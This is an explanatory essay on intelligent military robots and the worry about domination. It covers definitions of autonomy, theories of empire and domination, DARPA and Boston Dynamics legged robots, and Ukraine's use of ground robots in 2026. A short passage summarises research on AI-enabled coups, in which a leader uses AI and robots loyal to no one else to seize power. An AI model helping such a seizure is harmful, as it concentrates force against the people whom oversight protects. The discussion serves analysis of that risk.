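# Military robots and the fear of domination

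## What is an intelligent military robot, and what is the worry about domination?

Military robots are uncrewed machines that armies use to scout, carry loads, clear explosives or fight. Some fly or float, and others travel over land. Ground robots come closest to doing what foot soldiers do. *Robot Wars*, by the geographer Ian Shaw (2017), reports that the United States military invaded Iraq in 2003 with no ground robots and had 12,000 by the end of 2008. These included the PackBot, a small tracked machine that helped soldiers deal with roadside bombs. In 2026, ground robots in Ukraine also carry supplies, hold positions and fire weapons.

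Military robots have raised the fear that whoever controls enough of them, whether a government, a single ruler or a company, might use them to dominate other countries or their own population. How serious this danger is depends partly on what the robots can do without a person, and partly on what "dominate" means.

### Robots, and how much they do alone

The usual technical definition comes from the international standards body ISO, whose *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some degree of autonomy that can travel, handle objects or put things in position. The standard classifies mobile robots by whether they travel on wheels, tracks or legs. Legged robots usually have either two legs or four, and a four-legged one is called a quadruped or "robot dog". A humanoid has a body, a head and limbs, and looks and moves like a person. That shape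 appeals to armies because a two-legged machine with arms could in principle use the stairs, doors, tools and vehicles that people already have. Soldiers also use the term "unmanned ground vehicle", or more plainly "ground robot", for any land vehicle with no one aboard.

No standard defines when a robot counts as "intelligent". In military writing the word mostly refers to autonomy, which ISO defines as the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's current state and what it senses, without human intervention. A machine is more autonomous the better its decisions are and the less it depends on a person.

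Remote operation is at the other end, where a person controls the machine's movements from a distance in real time. A draft revision of the same glossary, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), gives bomb disposal as an example. The draft also describes a middle condition, where a person and a program steer at the same time and either can override the other. For example, the driver might take over the steering, or the program might brake to avoid a collision.

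Read strictly, the 2021 standard would not count some remotely operated machines as robots, because it lists a remotely operated arm as a "robotic device" instead. Armies still call their remotely driven vehicles robots, as does nearly everyone who writes about them. This loose usage does some harm, because a reader who learns that an army has a thousand robots may picture a thousand independent fighters when each one may be a vehicle that a person drives remotely.

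Most real machines combine human control and autonomy, and the mix differs by function. In a robot dog with a rifle on its back, for example, walking is almost wholly autonomous, because no person could command a dozen leg joints fast enough to keep it upright. The operator pushes a stick forward, and software works out where each foot goes. To navigate, the operator may steer by watching the camera picture, or may mark a destination on a map and leave the robot to locate itself, chart the obstacles and plan a route. A person can search the video for targets, or image-recognition software can pick out people and vehicles and keep the rifle pointed at one of them. To fire, a person may pull the trigger remotely, approve a shot that the software proposes, or switch the system on and let it shoot by itself.

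So the same robot dog can walk with a high degree of autonomy while a person fully controls its gun. Specialists say a human is "in the loop" if a person must approve each use of force, and "on the loop" if the machine fires without waiting for approval but a person watches and can call it off. An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

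A weapon older than the robot dog has the opposite mix of abilities. Since the 1980s, as Shaw notes, the US Navy has fitted warships with the Phalanx, an autonomous rapid-fire gun. It can fire by itself but moves only with the ship. In a one-year study of weapon systems, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI found the same unevenness across the field. Autonomy already supports mobility, targeting and intelligence, each a separate capability, and people define "autonomy" in many ways.

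It can be hard to tell from outside how autonomous a weapon is. The Kargu, a small Turkish attack drone, became notorious after a United Nations panel of experts suggested that it had operated in an autonomous mode. According to *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, from CEPA, a think tank on European security, the panel could produce no evidence for this. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone's software identifies and tracks targets but that a human operator must order the attack. An engineer on the project privately told CEPA's author the same, though both the engineer and STM had an interest in saying so. Nobody watching a strike could settle the matter, because the only difference between a drone that waits for permission and one that does not may be in the software.

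According to Shaw, the Pentagon argues for more autonomy because some threats will be too complex for human reactions, because a machine should keep working when it loses radio contact, and because having one person oversee several machines costs less than giving each its own pilot. The saving in people matters most for domination. A remotely driven robot moves its operator out of danger, but the operator can still refuse to take part. A robot that navigates and finds targets by itself needs less of a person's attention, so the same number of willing people can direct more force.

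### Empire, hegemony and domination

The political scientist Michael Doyle, whose *Empires* (1986) is a standard work on the subject, uses "empire" more narrowly than critics of military robots, who often apply it to any great power they dislike. According to Columbia Law School's summary of his work (2025), an empire is a relationship of effective political control that one political society, the metropole, imposes on another, the periphery. The control may be formal, with governors and flags, or informal. Student notes on the book, in Wikisum's *Doyle*, quote his test of whether a foreign state actually controls "who rules and what rules" in the weaker society. According to the notes, a quick military victory is not enough to make an empire, because a conquered society takes ten to twenty years to surrender control. Doyle compares the difference between brief subjugation and empire to that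 "between a stickup and slavery".

Doyle adds that anyone who explains an empire must also explain why the weaker side submits or why its resistance fails. The metropole's new weapons are at most half of the explanation of an empire.

Hegemony is a looser kind of leadership, in which one state shapes what others do abroad but leaves them to govern themselves at home. In *Hêgemonía*, Wilkinson (2008) traces the Greek word through the ancient historians, who used it mainly for the supreme command of allies in war. Some contrasted it with *arkhê*, rule by force. Hegemony was supposed to rest on merit and on the allies' consent, which they could withdraw.

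Athens moved from hegemony to empire in the fifth century BC. In 477 BC the Greek cities fighting Persia, tired of harsh Spartan commanders, willingly accepted Athenian leadership at sea. Under this hegemony, the allies in the Delian League supplied ships or money and decided together how to spend the common fund. Over the following decades, as Wilkinson recounts, Athens stopped members from leaving. Allies with their own forces became disarmed subjects who paid tribute, and Athens alone decided how to use the money, spending some of it on its own citizens. Eventually it took hostages, drove out people it distrusted, rewrote constitutions, and planted garrisons and colonists in allied cities. By then Athens ruled an empire, though Wilkinson finds no clear point at which the hegemony became one.

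Textbooks often contrast Sparta with Athens, but the difference is less clear than it sounds. Davidson, in *Empire*, for example, calls Sparta a hegemon because it had little interest in its allies' domestic politics. Yet Plutarch, whom *Athens and Its Allies* (2023) cites, describes the Spartans replacing tyrants with oligarchies in many cities.

Domination, an idea from political philosophy, is the broadest of the three. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes Philip Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, at its own discretion, in some of the choices open to the other. The interference need never happen. A slave-owner who leaves the people he owns in peace still dominates them, because they live as they please only as long as he allows it. An allied island that had given up its warships, and that Athens happened to leave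 alone, was not part of an empire by Doyle's test, since its people still chose their rulers. Athens nevertheless dominated the island, because Athens could decide to interfere and the island could no longer resist.

A definition of domination based on capacity can easily include too much. *Domination* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Keith Dowding's objection that some coalition of other people could always stop any of us from doing almost anything. If that were enough, everyone would be dominated all the time, and complaining of domination would be meaningless. Frank Lovett answers that the power has to be ready for use. A group dominates when its members have already solved the problem of acting together, or are about to. An army is about the clearest example, though a ruler can rely on it only as long as the soldiers keep obeying.

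Domination also doesn't require a foreign power, or even a government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roman republicans distinguished domination by the state from domination by private parties, so the idea applies to a company with its own robots as easily as to a president.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the worry can take the form of an argument with four premises.

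1. Robots make force cheaper for whoever owns them, in money and in the lives of the owner's own soldiers.
2. Robots take the place of people who might have refused an order.
3. Only a few actors control the robots.
4. The advantage lasts long enough for those actors to use it.

If all of this holds, a few people could impose their will on others who have no effective way to stop them, which is domination in Pettit's sense. Whether it would also be empire depends on what they did with the power and for how long.

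The worry about domination depends on the premises holding together. Cheap force by itself might only make war cheaper for everyone, including defenders. If many owners had obedient machines, they could check each other. If rivals break a monopoly within a year or two, it may end before its owner has conquered anyone, let alone held a country for the decade or more that Doyle's definition requires. And if every robot still needs a willing driver, the drivers could refuse, just as soldiers can.

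The worry is that robots could be used for domination abroad or at home. Abroad, a state would use its robots against other societies, and the questions are mostly about cost, resistance and how soon rivals catch up. At home, a head of state, a group of officers or the leadership of a company would use them against the country's own people. The main questions there are about obedience and how many people control the robots, because until now even a dictator has needed soldiers and police who would carry out orders.

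In both forms, the machines do what their controllers tell them. The argument would therefore stand even if engineers could guarantee that an AI system would never turn on the people who made it. More obedient machines could even increase the danger of domination.

The argument does not depend on superintelligence either, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. If only one group had superintelligence, it would matter mainly because it would widen and prolong that group's lead. *AI-enabled coups*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, focuses on less capable systems that still surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack.

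Two groups make this argument. Critics of American empire, including Shaw, argue that robots could serve the United States as a proxy army and entrench its power abroad without soldiers on the ground. AI researchers concerned about seizures of power, such as those at Forethought, argue that a leader with AI and robots loyal to no one else could carry out a coup even in an established democracy. The critics of American empire use "empire" more broadly than Doyle does. Shaw draws on the political scientist Chalmers Johnson, who described an American empire of military bases rather than territories. Drone bases can be part of such an empire even if the state running them doesn't decide who governs the host country.

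An opposing view holds that robots help weaker states resist conquest. Its supporters accept that robots make force easier to use, but argue that small countries under attack gain the most from this. Such countries lack people more than anything else, so a machine that replaces a soldier is worth more to them than to a large invader. Ukraine, which uses ground robots against a bigger Russian army, is the obvious example.

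Some older evidence partly supports this. *Assess Autonomous Weapons* (2024) describes how Islamic State fighters in Mosul in 2016 used drones to coordinate car bombs and mortars against Iraqi forces, and how Azerbaijan used armed drones and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target to dive on) in the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020. It suggests that forces without the sophisticated weapons of Western militaries may compensate by giving their own weapons more autonomy. These examples show that small states and armed groups can obtain such machines, but they are weaker evidence that the machines favour the defender, since Azerbaijan used its drones to prepare assaults. Shaw still accepts part of the argument, because the new weapons of the Cold War came from the American and Soviet arms industries, whereas robotics is advancing in many countries, and among armed groups,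 at once.

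## What did DARPA and Boston Dynamics build, and how do walking robots work?

Many of the walking robots that armies now test descend from research that the American military paid for. The main sponsor was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage technology for the Pentagon. The best-known company that built legged robots for DARPA was Boston Dynamics, a Massachusetts firm that the engineer Marc Raibert founded in 1992.

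### Why armies wanted legs

Wheels work well on roads but badly on soft or broken ground. In *Legged Robots*, Raibert (1986) estimated that wheeled and tracked vehicles could reach only about half of the earth's land, and that animals on foot could reach much more. A wheel has to roll over every part of a continuous path, including the worst parts, while a leg can use separate footholds and skip the ground between them. On a ladder, for example, legs can use the rungs, but the gaps between them stop wheels. Legs also let the body travel smoothly while the feet rise and fall, which helps when the machine is carrying something.

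The military wanted legged robots mostly to carry loads. Robert Mandelbaum, who ran DARPA's programme for animal-like robots, argued that they would spare the army from building roads because they could cross rugged country as pack mules do. Scientific American's *Leggy "BigDog" Robot Set to Step Up for the Military* connects his interest to the mountains of Afghanistan, where American troops were then fighting.

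Walking machines were difficult to control. In the mid-1960s Ralph Mosher of General Electric built a four-legged walking truck, 11 feet tall, that copied its driver's movements. Each of the driver's arms and legs worked a handle or pedal connected to one of the truck's legs, and the hydraulics pushed back when a leg met an obstacle. After about 20 hours of practice, Mosher could make it climb a stack of railway ties and push a stuck jeep out of the mud. But the truck needed a skilled driver using both arms and both legs, so it didn't reduce the number of people an army needed.

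In 1977 Robert McGhee's group at Ohio State University used a computer to coordinate 18 electric motors on a six-legged walking machine. It covered several yards a minute. It moved this slowly because it always kept its centre of mass above the area between the feet on the ground and avoided building up enough momentum to tip over. Raibert calls such machines static crawlers.

Animals crawl like this only when they are being careful. When they move fast, they let themselves tip and catch themselves with the next step. Raibert calls this active balance and expected it to make legged vehicles far more useful. A machine that can tip briefly without falling can use footholds that are far apart, follow a narrow path or jump.

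### How a robot keeps its balance

Raibert started a laboratory for legged machines at Carnegie Mellon University in 1980, and DARPA soon began funding it. Raibert, Brown and colleagues gave the agency their second report, *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion*, in 1983.

The laboratory's first machine had only one leg. It had to hop to stay up, so the engineers had to solve balance, but they could leave the coordination of several legs for later. The springy, telescoping leg swung from a hinge under the body, and a cable connected the machine to its power supply and a laboratory computer.

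To Raibert's surprise, a simple program could control the robot. The program handled hopping height, body attitude (the body's tilt) and forward speed separately, as if none of them affected the others.

A hopping robot's body bounces on the spring in its leg. Each bounce loses some energy, so the leg gives an extra push while the foot is on the ground. The hops settle at the height where the push replaces the energy lost.

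To keep the body level, the program twists the hip while the foot is on the ground, when the machine's weight stops the foot from slipping. The further the body has tilted, and the faster it is tilting, the harder the hip twists back:

τ = −k_p(φ − φ_d) − k_v·φ̇

Here τ is the torque at the hip, φ is the angle of the body, φ_d is the desired angle, and φ̇ is the rate at which the body's angle changes. The constants k_p and k_v, called gains, set how strongly the machine responds.

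Forward speed depends on where the foot lands. During each step the body swings over the foot like an upside-down pendulum, slowing down while it is behind the foot and speeding up once it has passed. If the foot lands midway along the distance the body will cover while the foot is down, the two effects cancel and the machine leaves the ground as fast as it landed. A body moving at speed v covers a distance vT while the foot is down for a time T, so this "neutral point" is vT/2 ahead of the body's position at landing.

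To change speed, the program moves the foot away from the neutral point. After the laboratory had moved to MIT, Raibert, Brown and colleagues (1989), in another report titled *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion*, gave the rule as:

x = vT/2 + k(v − v_d)

Here x is the forward distance from the point directly below the machine's centre of gravity to where the foot should land, v_d is the desired speed, and k is another gain. T isn't known in advance, so the program uses the duration of the previous step.

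Suppose the machine is running at its operator's chosen speed of 1 metre per second, and each foot stays down for 0.3 seconds. The correction is zero, and the foot lands 0.15 metres ahead. Then a shove from behind speeds the machine up to 1.5 metres per second. With k at 0.1 seconds, the rule gives 0.225 + 0.05, or 0.275 metres. Landing at 0.225 metres would have kept the machine running at its new speed. The extra five centimetres keep the body behind the foot for more of the step, which slows the machine down. If the machine had slowed to 0.8 metres per second, the foot would have landed only 0.10 metres ahead, and the body would have tipped forward and gained speed.

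The rule is only approximate, but the machine applies it at every step, so each step can correct errors from the last one.

The same program can control more legs. A running person has at most one foot on the ground at a time, so for a two-legged machine the program only needs to also track which leg is next and keep the idle one out of the way. For four legs, Raibert used what the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland had called a "virtual leg". A trotting animal moves its legs in diagonal pairs, so if the program makes each pair act as one leg, it can control a four-legged machine as if it had two.

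By 1988 one of the laboratory's bipeds had reached 5.9 metres per second, or 13 miles an hour. An apparatus held it to a single vertical plane, which made running easier because the robot could not fall sideways.

### BigDog and the robot mule

The laboratory machines could not have worked outdoors. According to *BigDog, the Rough-Terrain Quaduped Robot*, by Raibert, Blankespoor and colleagues, a practical vehicle still needed its own power supply and control that worked on rough ground.

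Boston Dynamics began work on BigDog, a walking robot, in 2002, according to Scientific American, and DARPA had put in $24 million by 2008. The Marine Corps and the Army also contributed money. A petrol engine drove a hydraulic pump, and pressurised oil moved four joints in each leg. About 50 sensors measured things like the joints' positions, the forces on them and the body's tilt. BigDog put a foot down, measured what happened and corrected itself, so it did not need to see where it was stepping.

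The version Raibert and colleagues describe weighed 109 kilograms and trotted at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk human walk. It once covered 10 kilometres in two and a half hours. It could carry 154 kilograms on flat ground, though 50 was more typical, and it climbed a 35-degree slope of loose stones. A person usually steered it and set its speed by radio while the on-board computer controlled the legs. In a few experiments it used a laser scanner to follow a person, or walked to a series of satellite-navigation points by itself. It was as loud as a motorcycle, and its builders planned a better muffler.

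DARPA and the Marines then paid for a larger version, the Legged Squad Support System, or LS3. Scientific American's *Robot Pack Mule to Carry Loads for G.I.s on the Move* describes a 30-month, $32 million contract for prototypes that could carry 400 pounds (181 kilograms) for 20 miles without refuelling. The loaded machine could weigh no more than about 570 kilograms and had to stay below 70 decibels. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Robot Dog Projects* dates the award to February 2009, though other accounts put it in 2010. A second contract in 2013, worth almost $10 million, paid for a quieter power supply and better protection against small-arms fire.

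Marines took the LS3 on patrols during a large Pacific exercise in the summer of 2014. It followed commands and crossed rough ground, but its engine still sounded like a lawnmower. Kyle Olson of the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab said the Marines saw "a loud robot that's going to give away their position". *Marine Corps Shelves Futuristic Robo-Mule Due to Noise Concerns* (Seck, 2015) also reports that nobody had worked out how to repair such a heavy machine in the field or fit it into an ordinary patrol.

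The team used the last of the money to build Spot, a smaller, battery-powered quadruped. Spot was quiet but could carry only about 40 pounds. It also had less autonomy than the LS3, so a person had to steer it the whole time. By the end of 2015 both machines were in storage, and the Marines had no plans to test or improve them.

The Marines had paid for one robot that was strong enough but too loud, and a quieter one that was too weak. They stopped for practical reasons, and nobody in Seck's account objects to robots in principle. They might have responded differently to a legged robot that was quiet, strong and easy to repair.

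### Cheetah, PETMAN and Atlas

DARPA funded Cheetah to find out how fast a four-legged robot could run. The robot bent and straightened its back to lengthen its stride, as a real cheetah does. Greenemeier, in *Is This Robo Cat the Future of Battlefield Recon?*, suggests that such a machine might one day scout on ground too rough for wheels.

In 2012 Cheetah reached 28.3 miles an hour over 20 metres, slightly faster than the sprinter Usain Bolt's peak speed. But it ran on a treadmill and had no wind to push against, as *Cheetah robot breaks its own land-speed record, and Bolt's* (2012) points out. WildCat, a related robot that ran freely on flat ground, reached 19 miles an hour, according to Boston Dynamics.

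PETMAN was a humanoid robot for testing protective suits. The Defense Department wanted a mannequin that would move like a soldier inside a chemical suit, to see whether the suit still worked. The National Research Council's *Soldier Protective Clothing and Equipment* (2008) concluded that engineers could meet most of the department's requirements individually, but not yet all in one machine. Boston Dynamics then built a robot the size of an average male soldier. It could walk at up to three miles an hour and do simple exercises, according to Fire Engineering's *Firefighting Technology*.

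Atlas was also a humanoid, but DARPA wanted it to respond to disasters. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, the agency announced the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for robots that could work in places too dangerous for people. According to AFCEA's *Boston Dynamics to Build Humanoid Robots for DARPA*, DARPA paid the company $10.9 million for a set of identical robots to lend to the teams with the best software. The first Atlas appeared in July 2013. It was 6 feet 2 inches tall, weighed 330 pounds and needed a cable for power and commands. WPI (2013), a university whose team received one, valued it at $2 million.

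For the finals in June 2015, DARPA had Boston Dynamics give Atlas its own battery and a wireless link. Twenty-three teams competed, some with Atlas and others with their own robots. Each team had an hour for eight tasks, including driving a car, crossing rubble, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. The organisers weakened the radio link because communications might be poor in a real disaster.

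*Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (Pellerin, 2015) reports that three teams completed all eight tasks, so time decided the order. KAIST, a South Korean university, won the $2 million first prize. Its robot, DRC-Hubo, finished in 44 minutes and 28 seconds (Crowe, 2015, *DRC-Hubo Humanoid Dominates DARPA Finals*). IEEE Spectrum attributes the win largely to a design that let the robot walk on two legs or roll on wheels. On a flat floor, it could roll and avoid walking on two legs, the hardest part of being a humanoid.

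Most of the humanoids fell, and no biped that fell got up again. For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, who ran one of the Atlas robots, asked the teams what had gone wrong. None of the robots had been moving fast enough to lose its balance through speed alone. Operators on all of the top six teams had made serious errors, each of which caused a fall, a failed task or a long delay. The software also coped badly with small surprises. One robot fell because it had misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres, and KAIST struggled with a drill bit slightly longer than the one used in practice. Atlas rarely ran for more than a few days without breaking down.

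Atkeson and colleagues concluded that none of the robots could have coped with the real Fukushima site. The same faults would have ruled them out as soldiers. The challenge also provides little evidence about what robots can do on their own, since people controlled them remotely throughout, with varying amounts of help from software.

Robots have become more independent since then. The team from IHMC, a Florida research institute, came second in 2015 with an Atlas that needed close human control for an hour. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, published in 2026, describes how IHMC's newer humanoid, Alex, goes through doors and sorts objects automatically in tens of seconds, with little attention from an operator. IHMC chose these tasks itself, so they don't show how Alex would cope with rubble or an enemy.

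### Electric legs

Two later changes made legged robots quieter, cheaper and steadier. The first was in the motors.

Hydraulic legs are strong, but they need a pump and oil, and in BigDog's case an engine. Electric motors are much quieter, but small ones spin fast with little torque, so engineers usually add a gearbox to lower the speed and increase the torque.

A gearbox with a ratio of 100 to 1 multiplies the motor's torque by about 100. It also adds friction and multiplies the motor's resistance to being moved from outside by 100 squared, or 10,000. When the foot of a leg with this gearbox strikes a rock, the joint hardly gives, so the gears take the shock and little of it can be detected at the motor.

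Engineers at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania used strong motors with little or no gearing. A gear ratio of 6 to 1 multiplies the motor's resistance to being turned by the leg only 36-fold, so the leg gives way when it hits something. Because an electric motor's torque is nearly proportional to its current, the controller can also estimate the force on the foot without a foot sensor. If the foot touches down early, the current changes and the controller can react at once. Kim and Wensing call such motors "proprioceptive" in *Design of Dynamic Legged Robots*, after the sense by which people know where their limbs are. The drawback is heat, since a motor with no gears needs a large current just to hold the robot up.

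The military funded this research too. In August 2026, the Reuters reporter Michael Martina traced it to DARPA-funded work at MIT and to an Army programme that ran from 2010 to 2020. With the Army's money, the Pennsylvania researchers removed the heavy gearboxes in 2016 and put the motors in the legs. In 2019 MIT presented Mini Cheetah, a small robot strong enough to do backflips. The researchers published their work openly, and the Chinese company Unitree later used it for its robot dogs.

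### Walking learned in simulation

The software also changed. Raibert and his colleagues wrote the rule for where a foot should go themselves. Since the late 2010s, engineers have increasingly had a computer find the rule by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning.

Engineers start with a simulated robot and a "policy", usually a neural network. Many times a second, the policy takes in the joint angles, the tilt of the body and the speed the operator wants, and produces a target position for each joint. At first the movements are random and the robot falls. The engineers write a scoring formula that gives points for moving at the right speed and subtracts them for falling, jerking or wasting energy. After each batch of attempts, the training program adjusts the network to make high-scoring movements more likely. Thousands of simulated robots can run at once, so a policy can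 accumulate years of practice in hours.

The simulation never matches the real world exactly. A robot whose policy relies on the simulated floor's exact friction may fall over on a real floor. Engineers therefore randomly vary the friction, the robot's weight and the strength of its motors, and shove the simulated robot, so that only a policy that copes with the whole range scores well. Motors with little gearing help because they are easier to simulate accurately. The physics is the same as in Raibert's laboratory, so a robot pushed forward still has to put a foot out in front.

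BigDog's engineers had used simulation as well, but only to test programs that they had written by hand.

In 2025 the RAI Institute, a research organisation that Raibert founded with Hyundai's money, used reinforcement learning to make a Spot robot run at 5.2 metres per second. With its standard software, Spot reaches 1.6 metres per second, the speed of BigDog's trot. The training improved only how Spot walks, not the choice of a route or a target.

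### From military contractor to car factory

Boston Dynamics relied largely on military contracts for its first two decades. Google bought it in December 2013, while the LS3 and Atlas projects were still running. Google said it would honour the existing contracts but did not plan to become a military contractor. It sold the company to the Japanese technology group SoftBank in a deal announced in 2017, and the South Korean carmaker Hyundai took control in 2021.

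Under these owners, Boston Dynamics turned to commercial customers. It sells a later version of Spot and a wheeled robot called Stretch that unloads trucks. Its main project is now a new, electric Atlas for factory work. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) reports that Hyundai was training the robot in October 2026 at its car plant in the US state of Georgia.

Hyundai plans to put Atlas to work there in 2028, at first sorting parts into the order the assembly line needs them. By 2030, Hyundai wants to be able to build up to 30,000 of the robots a year. Song (2026), in the Korean-language report *보스턴다이나믹스 IPO 속도 조절*, puts Boston Dynamics' losses from 2021 to 2025 at 1.76 trillion won, or about $1.2 billion. A Hyundai executive said in September that Boston Dynamics was unlikely to sell shares to the public in 2027 because it was still unprofitable and had not yet deployed Atlas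 at scale, according to KSL's *Exclusive-IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says* (2026). Hyundai's chairman is nevertheless raising his personal stake in Boston Dynamics to 25 percent, according to Lee (2026) in *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect*.

Boston Dynamics, the best-known maker of military walking robots, now depends on the carmaker Hyundai, and its largest planned market is factories. This makes it less dependent on the Pentagon. But if Hyundai reaches its production target, it will also be able to make far more humanoids than the handful DARPA ordered.

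### What the military wanted the robots for

There is only limited evidence that the United States developed these machines to dominate other countries. The military paid for them from Raibert's first hopping machines onwards, but it wanted BigDog and the LS3 to carry loads and PETMAN to test clothing. According to *DARPA-Funded Robot Designed for Disaster Relief Tasks* (Pellerin, 2013), the Defense Department presented Atlas, when it appeared, as a robot for humanitarian aid and disaster relief. Cheetah came closest to a combat role, as a possible scout.

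A military sponsor has a reason to talk about rescue rather than war, so its public statements are weak evidence of a robot's purpose. The contracts are better evidence because they set out what the company had to deliver. The published requirements for the LS3 cover payload, range, weight, noise and the ability to follow soldiers over rough ground, but do not mention a weapon. They still describe equipment for war. The Marines asked for protection against small-arms fire because they expected people to shoot at the robot, and a robot that carries a squad's supplies leaves the soldiers fresher for fighting.

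A robot built to drive a car, open a door and climb stairs at a damaged reactor could do the same in a raid. People had thought of fighting machines on legs long before DARPA paid for any. Raibert mentions a 1940s patent for a one-legged hopping tank whose erratic movement was supposed to make it hard to hit.

Armed robot dogs eventually appeared, mostly from other makers. Boston Dynamics and several competitors, including Unitree, pledged in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots. Martina reports that Chinese state television has since shown a modified Unitree robot firing a rifle. In September 2023, American Marines attached a rocket launcher to a small commercial Unitree robot and tested firing it remotely. Eight years earlier, the Marine Corps had put its own robot dog, Spot, into storage. An officer at its Warfighting Lab thought Spot might be useful for scouting, but it still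 needed a person to steer it.

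## What do ground robots do in armies today, and how much do they decide for themselves?

Military ground robots now mainly carry supplies to soldiers in dangerous places, the job the Marines wanted their robot mule to do before they put it into storage in 2015. Nearly all of these robots have wheels or tracks. Their largest use is in Ukraine. According to *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, Russian forces can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front. Ukraine is also short of soldiers, so it has strong reasons to send machines instead.

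### Supply runs in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry counts the missions on which ground robots deliver supplies or bring back the wounded. Its *Robots at work* (2026) reports 7,511 such missions for January 2026 and 25,143 for August, growth of about 19 percent a month. Ukrainform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026, in Ukrainian) and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (2026) give later figures. The Ukrainian state runs both outlets, and both take their numbers from the ministry, which has since lowered its August figure slightly.

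| Month (2026) | Missions | Change from previous month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | |
| February | 7,960 | +6% |
| March | 9,072 | +14% |
| April | 11,028 | +22% |
| May | 14,059 | +27% |
| June | 16,663 | +19% |
| July | 19,935 | +20% |
| August | 25,136 | +26% |
| September | 28,491 | +13% |
| October | 31,398 | +10% |
| November | 31,769 | +1% |

The number of missions barely grew in November, partly because the month is a day shorter than October. The daily average still rose by nearly 5 percent, to about 1,060. Bad weather may also have slowed growth. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's war logistics go robotic in battle zones* cites an officer with the call sign Makar, who commands a company of armed robots in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade. He said robots handled up to 80 percent of the brigade's logistics in summer, but only about 50 percent once the weather worsened and robots ran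 short.

The ministry's figures are better supported than most wartime claims, because units record each mission in DELTA, the army's battlefield software, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, check the results. But the checkers work for the same government that publishes the totals. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026) explains that units earn points for completed missions and exchange them for drones, robots and other equipment. This gives units a reason to record every trip, so some of the growth may come from better record-keeping.

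More units were certainly using robots, though. The ministry counted 67 such units in November 2025 and 167 in March 2026. Over those months, missions roughly tripled, from 2,900 to 9,072, while the average number per unit rose only from about 43 to 54. So most of the early growth came from units that had not used robots before.

Claims about the robots' share of all supply work need more caution. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska estimates that robots do 80 percent of this work along the front, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). This figure probably applies to the best-equipped units. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, by a former US marine who used robots to dispose of bombs, gives the same 80 percent for the 3rd Assault Brigade alone, and 90 percent for the heavily contested cities Pokrovsk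 and Myrnohrad.

*Machines instead of people* (2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, puts a ground robot's typical load at 200 to 300 kilograms, which is more than DARPA asked of the LS3. By the middle of 2026 the ministry had contracted for over 22,000 ground robots that year. They carry supplies, lay and clear mines, move jamming equipment into place and bring back the wounded. The Modern War Institute describes one robot that carried a soldier out of Russian-held territory in an armoured capsule, through repeated drone strikes and at least one mine blast.

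### Robots that fight

Fighting is a small part of what ground robots do. Tencore, a Ukrainian company that has delivered more than 4,000 of them, said in July 2026 that only "a very small number" were in combat roles (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*). The admission is credible because a manufacturer would normally want to advertise combat use. Tencore added that the number of combat missions was growing every month.

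Armed ground robots come in two main types. Some carry a machine gun or grenade launcher on a turret and are supposed to return. Others carry explosives, often anti-tank mines, and blow up at the target. These can deliver a much bigger charge than a small flying drone.

The most famous combat claim concerns a Droid TW 12.7, a remotely driven vehicle with a heavy machine gun. A spokesperson for Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps told Washington Technology that the vehicle defended an important intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025 without any Ukrainian deaths. Drones overhead watched for Russian soldiers, and an operator about 10 kilometres away fired the gun.

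Over the 45 days, however, the vehicle drove out to the intersection each day and withdrew to a covered position each evening, according to Makar, whose company operated it, in Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. Someone presumably recharged and reloaded it there. Makar was speaking to the robot's manufacturer, and the only sources for the story are the unit and the corps it belongs to. Even if their account is accurate, the robot did the job of a machine-gun team with continuous help from drones and people.

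Reports of Russians surrendering to robots also come mostly from Ukrainian sources. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Ground Drones Are Ushering in a New Era* reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade stormed a position in the summer of 2025 with explosive ground robots and flying drones, and that drones then led the prisoners to Ukrainian lines. *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that three Russian soldiers surrendered to a ground robot near the town of Lyman in January 2026.

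In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that unmanned machines alone had taken an enemy position "for the first time in the history of this war". He said the Russians there had surrendered and no Ukrainian infantry had taken part, but he gave no location. Experts who spoke to The Moscow Times for *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) saw the announcement mainly as public relations, and one of them, a former Ukrainian security officer, thought the position was probably small and secondary. Ukraine's state media had credited the 3rd Assault Brigade with much the same feat the year before.

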